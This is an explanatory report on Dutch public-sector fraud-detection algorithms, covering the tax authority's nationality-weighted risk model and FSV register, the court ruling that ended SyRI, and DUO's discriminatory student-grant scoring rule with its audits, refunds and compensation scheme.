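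The AP judged the second and third practices to be discriminatory as well as unlawful. The tax authority said the model's nationality indicator dated from 2013, but the AP could document its use only from March 2016 because the tax authority had kept no records of earlier training. The AP fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the three violations (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The minister had already admitted all three.

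The AP based its finding of discrimination on nationality, but Amnesty went further and alleged racial profiling. The government replied that checking for Dutch citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this, because a model that treats everyone without a Dutch passport as a higher risk distinguishes by nationality, even if it treats all other countries the same. It is harder to show that the indicator amounted to racial profiling, since it treated Dutch citizens of every background alike. Amnesty argues that nationality is a component of ethnicity, and cites officials who called a group of Caribbean families an "Antillean nest".

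### FSV, the fraud register

The tax authority used its fraud register, FSV, from November 2013 to February 2020. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) counted at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses in it. That total of about 274,000 is probably the source of the often-quoted figure of 270,000.

Staff registered proven fraud in FSV, but also suspicions and requests for information from other public bodies, so an entry did not prove that someone had done anything wrong. Some entries included data about health, nationality or criminal matters. Officials consulted the register when building risk models and deciding whether to fine people who owed taxes or benefits. They also shared information from it with others. An unproven suspicion could therefore affect decisions unrelated to the original tip.

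The AP imposed a €3.7 million fine on 12 April 2022. Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a law firm's overview of privacy fines, lists the lack of a legal basis, incorrect data and poor security among the reasons. In setting the amount, the AP also considered the tax authority's earlier violations, including its use of nationality. The AP concluded that the tax authority and the ministry had for years been careless and negligent about data protection and had worked in a discriminatory way.

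In August 2025, after the fines, the AP asked the tax authority for a plan to test its selection tools, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). The tax authority was still under intensified supervision in March 2026, when the AP sent its *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026).

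The harm FSV did is difficult to measure. The number of entries shows how many people were at risk, but not how many lost money or a payment plan because an official looked them up. People on the list also receive nothing from a privacy fine.

### Did an algorithm cause the scandal?

People outside the Netherlands often describe the affair as an algorithm accusing innocent parents of fraud, and there is a serious argument for that description. Software selected the applications that officials would examine, nationality raised the score, and parents could not find out why they had been chosen. The parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy concluded in 2024 that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation. It also criticised the tax authority for confusing the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

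The timing is a problem for this explanation because the wrongful accusations began in 2005, eight years before the model existed. The all-or-nothing rule also predated the model and was not part of it.

Uijlenbroek told the AP that the CAF cases, the best-known group investigations, began with tips from inside or outside the tax authority, for example from municipalities or health inspectors. These investigations did not start with a score either.

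The scores played a small part in these investigations. The AP reported in 2020 that CAF sometimes added them to a tip it had already received. The ministry nevertheless told parliament in December 2021 that CAF investigations in the benefits branch had not used the model. Four months later it had to correct this, saying that a team involved in starting CAF investigations had added the scores to its assessments, and that officials had also used them in projects with other agencies and in work on terrorist financing. PwC, an accounting firm hired by the Ministerie van Financiën to investigate, found in 2023 that this wider use had not directly led to corrected or stopped benefits, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*.

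Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, has published odds ratios for people of foreign descent that can be used to compare the model with other ways of selecting people. A ratio of 1 would mean the same odds as for everyone else.

| How people came under suspicion | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| CAF investigations | 16.10 | not available |
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | 6.99 | 5.08 |
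| Selection for large benefits | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| FSV | 5.25 | 3.90 |

If a method selects 1% of parents of Dutch descent, an odds ratio of 8.39 means it selects about 7.8% of parents of foreign descent, and a ratio of 16.10 means it selects about 14%. By this measure, the imbalance in 2014 was greatest in the CAF investigations, where people chose the targets. The model's imbalance was still large in 2018, the year the nationality indicator lost its value. Many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens anyway, so other indicators must have contributed a good deal.

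The ratios do not show why officials selected any particular parent, but they can still matter in a complaint. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens holds that the tax authority must prove that it did not discriminate, and assesses each complaint individually.

Staff capacity limited the number of checks, so without the model officials would probably have checked other families instead. The model therefore mainly affected which families ended up in a harsh system. If it was better than other methods at finding small errors, it may also have increased the number of large repayments, but the available figures don't show whether it did.

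Amnesty claims less than many people who cite it. *Xenophobic Machines* calls the model a "small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal and says that not all the harm came from discrimination. Even in Amnesty International's much sharper press statement, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), Merel Koning blames "a disgraceful process which included a xenophobic algorithm".

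Matching lists of names gives the closest available figure for the share of victims the model selected. *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* finds 5,439 recognised victims among the people selected from 2014 to 2019, including 4,451 selected for childcare benefit. Statistics Netherlands already had more than 25,000 recognised victims on file in 2022, so the overlap is at most about 22%, or 18% for childcare checks alone. These figures exclude 2013, for which the data are incomplete. The overlap also does not establish that selection caused the harm, since a parent could have been harmed in a CAF case in 2014 and selected for an unrelated check in 2017.

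Most of the people the model affected are not recognised victims, because three quarters of those it selected were scrutinised over rent benefit and the victims' scheme is for childcare benefit. In April 2022 the ministry promised to look into compensation for people selected by the model and to compare them with people the benefits branch had entered in FSV. In December 2024 it had still not decided on compensation.

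## Why did a court stop the SyRI fraud detection system?

Like the tax authority, the Ministry of Social Affairs looked for fraud in large collections of data. It used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine records from several agencies and told them which people seemed worth investigating. On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that the government could use data to fight fraud, but objected that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI picked people out and that no independent body reviewed whether a project needed so much personal information.

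### Where SyRI came from

Dutch agencies matched each other's records long before SyRI had its own law. In 2003 a group of them agreed to run joint "intervention teams" against benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal employment. One early project, Waterproof, used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities, as the Hague District Court recounts in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). After the data protection authority criticised this, the ministry's investigators built a closed environment called the "black box", where they linked records and developed risk profiles until 2010.

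Between 2008 and 2014 the intervention teams carried out 160 projects, 22 of them with SyRI or its precursors. SyRI got its legal basis in January 2014. Parliament passed the law without debate, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius note in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021). When the government drew up the detailed rules later that year, the data protection authority and the Council of State objected that the rules hardly limited the amount of personal data that could be used. The government largely ignored their objections.

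### How a project worked

A project began when two or more agencies asked the minister to use SyRI. Municipalities, UWV, the tax authority, the immigration service, the Social Insurance Bank (which pays state pensions) and inspectorates could join a request. The request had to state the project's purpose and duration, the data the agencies would supply, and the indicators and risk model they wanted to use.

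The rules listed 17 categories of data. They included work, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits, fines, permits, student finance, civic integration duties and a person's record of complying with the law. For health insurance, agencies could share only whether someone had it. Matching then went through five steps:

1. The agencies sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. It merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes.
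2. A computer compared the coded records with the risk model and marked people, companies or addresses as "potential hits".
3. The Inlichtingenbureau restored the identities behind the hits and sent their data to the ministry. It had four weeks to destroy the files it still held.
4. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate studied the hits, removed false ones and decided which cases deserved an investigation.
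5. The minister sent the agencies a risk report on each remaining person or company.

The coding hid people's identities during the first comparison, but it did not make the data anonymous, because the Inlichtingenbureau kept the key.

A risk report was not a finding of fraud, and an agency could not penalise someone based on it alone. The ministry could keep the report in a register for up to two years and pass it to the police or public prosecutors if they asked. If the analysts decided against a report, the ministry had to destroy that person's data within four weeks of completing the analysis.

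Most people in the files never knew that SyRI had processed their data. The minister had to announce each project in the Government Gazette, but nobody had to tell residents that their data had been used or that a report on them existed. They could ask to see the register, but people who didn't suspect they were in it had no reason to ask. The ministry had a model letter for informing a neighbourhood, but municipalities did not have to send it.

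### The secret score

During the court case, the State outlined the risk model. Each indicator was worth a number of points, with more points for less probable circumstances, and anyone who scored below a fixed cut-off was not a potential hit.

Suppose the cut-off is ten points. A man receives welfare as a single person but healthcare benefit at the rate for a married couple, which scores six. He has also registered several vehicles in a short time, which scores five. His total of 11 makes him a potential hit, but either one alone would have left him below the cut-off. Both circumstances resemble examples that the government gave, but the points and the cut-off are invented because the government kept the real ones secret.

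A risk score partly measures how unusual someone's circumstances are, which is different from how likely they are to be cheating. For example, a person with a high score may have recently divorced and forgotten to update one of their benefits. The State said that the inspectorate had validated the model and that its indicators had worked in practice, but it gave the judges no evidence they could check.

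### Where the government used it, and what it found

After SyRI got its legal basis, the government started five projects. One was called G.A.L.O.P. II, and the other four covered the Afrikaander neighbourhood and Bloemhof and Hillesluis in Rotterdam, vulnerable neighbourhoods in Capelle aan den IJssel, and Schalkwijk in Haarlem. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

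The projects seem to have achieved very little. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) cites a June 2019 report in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius write more cautiously that SyRI was apparently never very successful. Neither paper gives results for each project, so the claim that SyRI found no fraud rests on the newspaper report.

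### The case against the State

In March 2018 a coalition of organisations and two well-known writers took the State to court. The lead claimant was the NJCM, the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists. The others included two privacy and civil rights groups, an organisation defending the privacy of psychotherapy patients, and the National Client Council, which represents people on benefits. The trade union federation FNV joined later. The writers, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, helped bring the case to television talk shows through a campaign called "Suspected in Advance".

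The court declared the writers' claims inadmissible because they had not shown a concrete connection between SyRI and their own lives. This was hard to show because the State did not tell people whether SyRI had processed their data. The client council's claims failed too, because it had no legal personality. The case could still go ahead because Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of a general interest.

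Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, sent the court a letter as an outside adviser, which is unusual in a Dutch case. He argued that the government was using SyRI exclusively in areas with many poor residents, migrants and ethnic minorities. In public he called it a "surveillance state for the poor". Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the letter probably influenced the outcome. (Zuiderveen Borgesius sits on the editorial board of the NJCM's journal, as the article discloses.)

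The claimants called SyRI a dragnet that used data mining and deep learning, a form of machine learning. The State replied that it only looked for discrepancies in existing data, using "a simple decision tree". The court could not tell who was right, because the State would not disclose the model or its indicators. It accepted ministers' assurances that SyRI did not currently use deep learning, but noted that the legislation allowed it.

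The State feared that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew the indicators. This is a reasonable argument against publishing them, but a much weaker one for giving judges nothing they could verify. The government had also refused to give the information to parliament, in case it leaked.

### Why SyRI failed the "fair balance" test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government may interfere with it only if the interference is in accordance with the law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life but disagreed about whether the State could justify the interference.

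The court largely accepted the State's arguments on the second condition. The judges called social security a pillar of Dutch society and accepted that fraud threatened public support for it. The State cited €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and the claimants did not contest these figures. The court also rejected the argument that the government had to prove beforehand that SyRI worked.

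To be necessary, however, the interference also had to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life. The court held that a state has a "special responsibility" to strike that balance when it applies new technology, an idea it took from a European ruling about British police storing DNA profiles and fingerprints. It then drew on three principles of EU data protection law, which require organisations to be open about how they process data, use it only for a specified purpose, and use no more than they need.

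SyRI failed the first of these because people who did not know which facts counted against them could not explain those facts or point out a mistake. People whom the model cleared could not know whether the government had good grounds for processing their data. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would make connections based on "a lower socio-economic status or an immigration background", but without the indicators it could not check for discrimination or judge whether the safeguards were adequate. The analysts' check in the second phase did not solve this, because their method was secret too.

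The court wrote that there had to be either insight into SyRI's model and indicators or further legal safeguards to make up for the lack of it. A state could therefore, in theory, keep some indicators secret if, for example, an independent body examined them.

The court's other main objection was that no independent body assessed the combination of data. Each agency had to assess only whether its own contribution was necessary, and the judges found it hard to think of any personal data that agencies could not feed into SyRI. Tax, housing and debt data may each be proportionate for a project, but together they reveal far more about a household than any one of them does.

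The minister took advice from a national steering group, the LSI, but the advice was not binding and the group's members had an interest in catching fraud. The inspectorate belonged to the group, could take part in projects and made the final selection of suspects. The State had not carried out a privacy impact assessment for each project, and its general assessment predated the current EU rules.

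### What the ruling did and did not stop

The court removed the legal basis for SyRI but refused most of what the claimants had asked for.

| Request | Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Set aside the rules on SyRI itself (section 65 of the law and a chapter of the decree) | Yes |
| Set aside section 64, which lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud | No, it does not in itself violate Article 8 |
| Disclose the risk models from two projects | No, an administrative court can deal with this |
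| Destroy all data collected for SyRI | No, the request was too general |

The judges also said that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8. They distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which Dutch courts had approved data matching, because those cases involved a limited set of data and profiles based on objective criteria. The claimants did not seek damages, and the only money the court awarded was €3,250.51 in legal costs.

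### The questions the court avoided

The court said there was a risk that SyRI discriminated and that it could not assess the safeguards, but it did not decide whether SyRI actually discriminated. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius call it innovative that the court considered discrimination in a ruling about private life. Appelman and colleagues worry that this approach treats discrimination as a technical problem that more transparency can solve, when the first question should be whether the government may treat poor people as suspects in this way.

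Their criticism is partly fair. Officials had chosen to use SyRI only in problem districts, and the court could have examined that choice more closely without seeing the model. It said only that such targeting need not be unlawful in every case. But the court could hardly have found the model discriminatory without seeing the indicators or any figures on whom the model flagged.

The claimants also argued that a risk report was a decision of the kind Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, generally forbids. The article covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The court agreed that a report significantly affected people, even if no investigation followed, but declined to say whether it was an automated decision. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on the common defence that a computer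 only selects cases and an official decides.

Appelman and colleagues also object that the court skipped the first condition of Article 8, that an interference must be in accordance with the law. That condition requires rules clear enough for people to foresee how the government will apply them. They argue that the court went straight to the balance of interests and so made secrecy look like a defect that the State could fix with enough safeguards.

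Both articles question the court's use of EU principles to interpret a convention of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation. The court also suggested that the convention protects personal data at least as well as EU law does, but van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius say the reverse is true. For instance, data protection law covers an entry in a phone book, but the entry does not necessarily interfere with private life. They do not expect the mistake to cause problems in practice, and it is unlikely to have affected this case because SyRI clearly involved people's private lives.

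### Data sharing after SyRI

The government announced on 23 April 2020 that it would not appeal and would stop using SyRI. The agencies could still work together under section 64. In 2022 the central government published an impact assessment for a project in which the LSI's partners would exchange and compare personal data (Rijksoverheid, 2022). The document describes such an assessment as mandatory, so practice had moved towards what the court wanted, at least on this point. Two years later the Ministry of Social Affairs commissioned a study of privacy and discrimination in the partnership, Pro Facto's *Privacy en non-discriminatie bij samenwerking in de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024).

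Meanwhile the government was working on a broader law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS), which opponents called "Super SyRI". The bill predated the judgment, as the Council of State had advised on it in November 2019 (Raad van State, 2020).

The act covers four existing partnerships (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). One works on the integrity of the financial sector, one traces hidden assets, one fights organised crime, and one deals with complex cases such as domestic violence and youth crime. None has benefit fraud as its main task, so the nickname misrepresents the act's present scope.

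Opponents were more worried about what the government could add later. The bill before the Senate in 2021 let the government add other partnerships by decree, including ones on social welfare. Appelman and colleagues argued that this left almost no limit on the data and systems involved, and kept the details out of a full parliamentary debate. For a similar reason, the Council of State had advised separate laws for each field. Computable reported that the FNV and the National Client Council feared new benefits affairs, and that the AP opposed several drafts.

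The government answered in the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* that the partnerships needed an adequate legal basis for processing data. It also argued that clear rules would prevent information from becoming fragmented and would protect the people concerned. According to Computable, people are notified when the organisations exchange their data, which SyRI's rules never required.

The bill changed considerably in parliament, and the Council of State eventually concluded that the changes largely met its requirements (Privacy-Web, *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs) deel 1*). The Senate passed it on 18 June 2024. A second act followed eight days later to secure parliament's involvement when the government adds a partnership (Staatsblad, *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2024). Under the proposal in the Staatscourant (2023),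 the minister could act alone on new partnerships only in urgent situations.

The WGS took effect on 1 March 2025. On 20 November 2026 the government sent parliament a review by the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners of the law's introduction. The consultancy had also worked on the 2024 study of the LSI (1848.nl, *Invoeringstoets Wet gegevensverwerkingen door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs)*, 2026).

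## How did a simple score at the student finance agency discriminate, and what did the state repay?

From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the student finance agency, used a scoring rule to help decide which students to visit at home to check whether they really lived there. Researchers have published the rule, which used a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address, but not nationality or origin. It still rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and the choices of DUO's staff then widened the gap. The state has promised refunds to about 10,000 people and plans to offer each of them at least €2,000 more.

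### The grant and the address checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. The difference is about €2,300 a year, according to Erasmus Magazine's April 2026 article *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*. To qualify, students must live at a different address from their parents and be registered there. Some register elsewhere but still live at home. In 2011 the state secretary Halbe Zijlstra estimated that these false registrations cost the treasury a few dozen million euros a year, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

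A change in the law allowed DUO to send inspectors to students' homes unannounced, and to fine students as well as reclaim the extra grant. The change also lowered the standard of proof, according to Amnesty International's November 2024 briefing *Profiled Without Protection*. DUO only had to show that misuse was probable, while a student needed hard evidence to refute it.

DUO developed its risk profile between 2009 and 2011. The designers relied on what they called their "experiences" and "common sense", and DUO did not test whether the profile worked before using it nationwide. For much of the following decade, DUO mainly checked vocational students, because new students in higher education could not get the grant between 2015 and 2023.

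### How the score worked

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the full formula:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. The points for age and distance ranged from 5 to 120. The table shows a selection.

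| Distance from parents | Age 15–18 | Age 21–22 | Age 25–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 120 | 105 | 80 |
| 2–5 km | 85 | 65 | 45 |
| 10–20 km | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 20–50 km | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| 50–500 km | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The adjustment added up to 30 points for some students aged 21 or over, depending on how old they were when they left home and on the ages in DUO's and the municipality's records. A total of 80 or more meant "very high risk", 60 to 79 "high", 40 to 59 "medium", 20 to 39 "low" and 1 to 19 "very low". If DUO did not know how far away the parents lived, the score was zero.

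Two hypothetical 21-year-olds who each live 3 kilometres from their parents and have no adjustment would both start with 65 points. The one on a basic vocational course would score 78 (1.2 × 65), which is high risk, while the one studying law at a research university would score 52 (0.8 × 65), which is medium risk. If the vocational student moved to a room 30 kilometres from her parents, her score would drop to 24, which is low risk.

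### From a score to a fine

DUO employees chose whom to visit from the scored list. Verfassungsblog's *A Scandal on AI in Administration, Again* (2023) describes five employees who looked at the size of the home, the number of people registered there and whether the student lived with a relative. Living with a brother or an aunt counted as a warning sign, according to DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*, although the law entitles such students to the larger grant. DUO instructed employees not to select student houses or care institutions for visits.

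Inspectors from an outside firm then went to the address. They might check whether there were enough clothes in the wardrobe, count the toothbrushes and see whether anyone had slept in the bed. They also came in the daytime and during holidays, when students are often out. After three failed attempts, they questioned the neighbours. Verfassungsblog reports that DUO could treat statements from two neighbours as enough evidence, even if they said little more than that they hadn't seen a student around.

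The inspectors sent DUO a report, and DUO decided without first discussing it with the student. If DUO concluded that the student did not live at the address, it reclaimed the extra grant and could add a fine. The bill was often thousands of euros and sometimes more than €10,000.

Between 2012 and 2023 inspectors visited about 22,000 students, and DUO penalised about 10,000 of them. A penalty is weak evidence of misuse, as with the tax authority's checks. The standard of proof was low, and students who took DUO to court won one case in four.

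### What the investigations found

In June 2023 the Higher Education Press Agency, the investigative platform Investico and NOS op 3, the youth programme of the broadcaster NOS, reported that most of the students DUO accused had a migration background. The journalists had approached 70 lawyers, 32 of whom shared 376 files. The student had a migration background in 367 of them.

People who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those DUO checked, so the figure cannot show how much more likely DUO was to visit a student with a migration background. But it was lopsided enough to need an explanation, and the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the use of the risk profile within days. He then commissioned PwC to investigate.

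In early 2024, PwC found it plausible that DUO had checked applicants in neighbourhoods with many residents with a migration background more often than the risk profile alone would predict. PwC also found that people had known since 2010 that DUO employees mainly picked vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for visits. A few years later, DUO noticed "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports. DUO did not change the model after either warning. PwC did not examine individual cases, so it did not determine how many students DUO had wrongly penalised.

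PwC had no data on the students' own backgrounds. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) later supplied this data as group totals, and the non-profit Algorithm Audit used it for a follow-up study, which parliament received in May 2024. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter from the education ministry, reports that DUO's rule rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and that employees selected them for a home visit six times as often. If the sixfold gap includes the twofold one, the employees added more to the imbalance than the score did.

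The researchers found no indication that individual officials had discriminated deliberately. The minister said that work instructions can also cause bias, such as the exclusion of student houses. This could plausibly shift visits towards students who lodge with family, but it is a weaker explanation for the pattern in surnames that had been known since 2010.

### Demographic parity

Algorithm Audit's comparison of high-risk ratings tests for demographic parity, which means that a scoring system rates the same share of each group as high risk. If DUO's rule rated 15% of students of Dutch origin as high risk, parity would require it to do the same for 15% of students with a non-European background. With the twofold gap that the audit found, it would instead rate 30% of them as high risk.

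This test doesn't account for differences in how often groups break the rule, so a system could fail it and still identify misuse accurately. Holstege and colleagues chose it partly because they had scores for nearly 300,000 students but outcomes for only the 3,179 whose cases DUO had reviewed by hand. It also suits the legal question, since a claim of indirect discrimination begins with an unequal effect.

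### Finding the affected group without ethnic data

Most organisations could not repeat this comparison on their own systems, because EU privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, therefore tested a tool for finding unequal treatment without such data. They used DUO's records on 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. The earlier audit had shown which students were worse off, so the researchers could check whether the tool's results agreed with the audit's.

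The tool received each student's type of education, age band and distance band, and whether DUO's rule rated them high risk. It then worked as follows:

1. Put all the students in one group.
2. Find the group whose members' ratings vary most. A group that is half high risk varies a lot, while a group with hardly any high-risk students varies little.
3. Split that group in two, keeping students with similar education, age and distance together.
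4. Repeat until any further split would make a group too small.
5. Compare the share of high-risk ratings in each group with the share among all other students, using a fifth of the records that played no part in forming the groups.

The last step guards against false alarms. A program that searches for contrasts will find some by chance, but these should disappear in new data.

For 2014, the tool produced three groups from the 214,599 students whose distance from their parents was known. The researchers then used the CBS totals to estimate how many students in each group had a non-European background.

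| Students in the group | Number | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| At research universities, typically far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly at universities of applied sciences | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education and close to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

In the 2019 data, 46% of students in one group were rated high risk, and an estimated 36% of that group had a non-European background. In the other group, 17% were rated high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background.

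The 50% in the table is the high-risk share of a group of similar students, most of whom had no non-European background. If background made no difference within each group, the 2014 figures would imply high-risk ratings for about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others. This gap is smaller than the twofold gap in the direct comparison with students of Dutch origin, so the grouping probably hides part of the inequality.

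DUO was also an easy test for the tool, because the score depended almost entirely on the three characteristics that the tool used to form its groups. Anyone with the table of weights can see that vocational students living near their parents scored highest. The tool should be more useful for a complicated model that is hard to interpret. Even then, someone needs outside information to find out what kind of people are in the worst-off group. The researchers present the tool as a starting point for human experts, who must still judge whether a difference between groups amounts to discrimination.

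### Why the criteria had no justification

Type of education and distance from parents were proxies for origin. Students in vocational education and students living within 10 kilometres of their parents were more likely to have a non-European background, and both characteristics raised the score. The role of age is less clear, because students aged 23 or over were also more likely to have a non-European background, but the rule gave them fewer points than teenagers living at the same distance.

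DUO could not justify this unequal effect, because it had never based its criteria on validated research or properly evaluated them. A later analysis of random checks from 2014 and 2017 found that age and level of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. The rule was hardest on vocational students, and for them the analysis supported none of the three criteria. DUO could probably have discovered this years earlier, since the random checks had already taken place.

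The AP also concluded in November 2024 that the algorithm was discriminatory. Amnesty International welcomed the government's response but said that neither the AP nor the government had fully tested the criteria against the ban on discrimination, leaving other agencies without a clear standard. Amnesty also accused DUO of discriminating by social class, because the formula explicitly gave vocational students a higher score. The government has not acknowledged this. Amnesty wants parliament to add socio-economic status to the grounds that Dutch equality law protects.

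### The halt and the apology

Dijkgraaf stopped the use of the risk profile in June 2023 and had DUO select students for checks at random. He also paused pending cases, according to Rijksoverheid's *Update controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2023). On 1 March 2024 he acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised on behalf of the cabinet. He repeated the apology in a debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer.

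About 5,000 students whose details DUO could still use received a personal letter of apology and an invitation to talk. Only 83 came to the eleven meetings. Some said they had felt defenceless against the government. Many attendees understood why DUO carried out checks but objected to its methods.

The apology did not include compensation. "For now they have only said sorry," the students' lawyer Gülsüm Çekiç said in Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* (2024). She said many of her clients had run into financial difficulty after repaying their grants and paying fines.

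### Refunds for everyone DUO had penalised

A court case made it hard for the government to let the old decisions stand. On 29 October 2024 the Overijssel District Court ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully, because it had selected her through a discriminatory process. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled its decision. The judge added that the home visit findings would not have been strong enough anyway, according to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*. The student was also a victim of the childcare benefits affair.

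About 80 similar cases were pending, and 23 people had asked DUO to reopen closed ones. Dijkgraaf's successor, Eppo Bruins, expected them to win. On 11 November 2024 he announced that DUO would cancel every fine and repayment it had imposed through the old selection process between 2012 and June 2023. Students who had lost the larger grant but stayed registered at the same address would receive what they had missed.

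The government set aside €61 million. Of this, €47 million was for refunds to about 10,000 current and former students, an average of about €4,700 each, and €14 million was for running the operation.

People who broke the rule by living with their parents will get their money back too. Bruins called this socially undesirable but saw no lawful way to avoid it, because DUO could not use the evidence from the visits or establish where someone had lived years earlier. He also thought refunding everyone would be cheaper than waiting for each person to apply. Nobody can say how much of the money will go to people who broke the rule, because the only evidence against them came from the flawed checks.

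DUO first dealt with people who had already asked it to reopen their cases. In early 2025 the ministry released €200,000 for several dozen students, according to Advalvas' *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO*. DUO then told the wider group by letter that repayment could take "several years". Delta's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* notes that DUO called the decisions unjust in the letter but did not mention discrimination.

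The main operation began in September 2025 with the simplest files. Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), a progress report from June, lists several reasons for the slow pace. Some people are behind on their student debt, some have already won part of their case, and DUO lacks current contact details for others. The report does not state how many people have received their money. The ministry expects to finish the refunds in 2028.

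### Compensation on top of the refund

On 2 April 2026 a third minister, Rianne Letschert, accepted that the state was liable for harm that a refund does not cover, such as the distress of an accusation or the cost of borrowing money to pay a fine. In Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), she wrote that DUO's decisions had breached the ban on discrimination and EU data protection law, and that the home visits had violated students' right to privacy. Under Dutch law, a public body is in principle responsible for the damage caused by its unlawful decisions.

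Letschert's plan also covers people who received visits during DUO's pilots between 2009 and 2012.

| Group | Approximate size | Fixed offer | Can they claim actual losses instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited from 2012 to 2023, no penalty | 12,000 | €500 | No |
| Visited from 2012 to 2023 and penalised | 10,000 | €2,000 plus statutory interest | Yes |
| Visited during the pilots | At most 4,000 | As above, depending on whether DUO took action against them | Only if it did |

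DUO will contact people in the first two groups. It has no precise list of the people it visited during the pilots, so they have to come forward themselves.

A former student who repaid €6,000 in 2018, for example, gets that money back and can accept another €2,000 plus interest if she gives up any further claim. If repaying cost her much more, for instance because she had to borrow at a high rate, she can instead ask DUO to assess her actual losses. She then permanently loses the fixed offer, has to prove the damage and may get less than €2,000. The ministry will pay for independent legal advice and has reserved €4 million for it. Parents in the childcare benefits affair, by contrast, receive at least €30,000.

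The compensation is expected to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. If everyone accepted the fixed offers, the payments would total roughly €30 million before interest, less than the administrative costs.

DUO will handle the claims itself, although some students doubt that it can judge them objectively. Letschert argued that this would let people receive their refund and compensation offer together, and that legal advice and a fixed framework for assessing losses would protect them. The arrangement is convenient for people who take the fixed sum, but Letschert's argument is weaker for those who contest their losses, because the agency that wrongly penalised them will decide how much compensation they get.

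Some also oppose paying people who did misuse the grant. In an April 2026 parliamentary motion, *Alleen schadevergoeding voor wie onterecht als fraudeur is aangemerkt* ("Compensation only for those wrongly labelled as fraudsters"), Boomsma called it unjust to reward people for fraud. This objection is stronger than it was against the refunds, because the money goes beyond restoring what DUO took. But DUO still has no lawful evidence to distinguish those who misused the grant from those who didn't. Letschert accepted that some offenders would benefit, and noted that a student's past conduct might still count when DUO assesses individual losses.

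The ministry planned to start making offers after the summer of 2026, beginning with people DUO had penalised. It expected offers to people DUO had visited but not penalised to start at the end of 2026, and planned to finish the last individual claims in 2030.

### What will replace the old checks

DUO still selects students at random, but now announces home visits by letter. In a 2025 trial, it asked randomly chosen students to send proof of their address, such as a rental contract. Most did, and the ministry has made such requests a permanent part of the checks. The ministry wants DUO to try these milder methods before visiting a student's home, and aims to introduce the new process during the 2026–27 academic year.

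The ministry is also working on a new risk-based selection model, but it reported in June that a shortage of clean, reliable data is an obstacle. Records from before June 2023 mostly concern students whom DUO chose through the discriminatory process, so they have the same weakness as the tax authority's training data. Many of the recorded outcomes also rest on evidence that DUO can no longer use.

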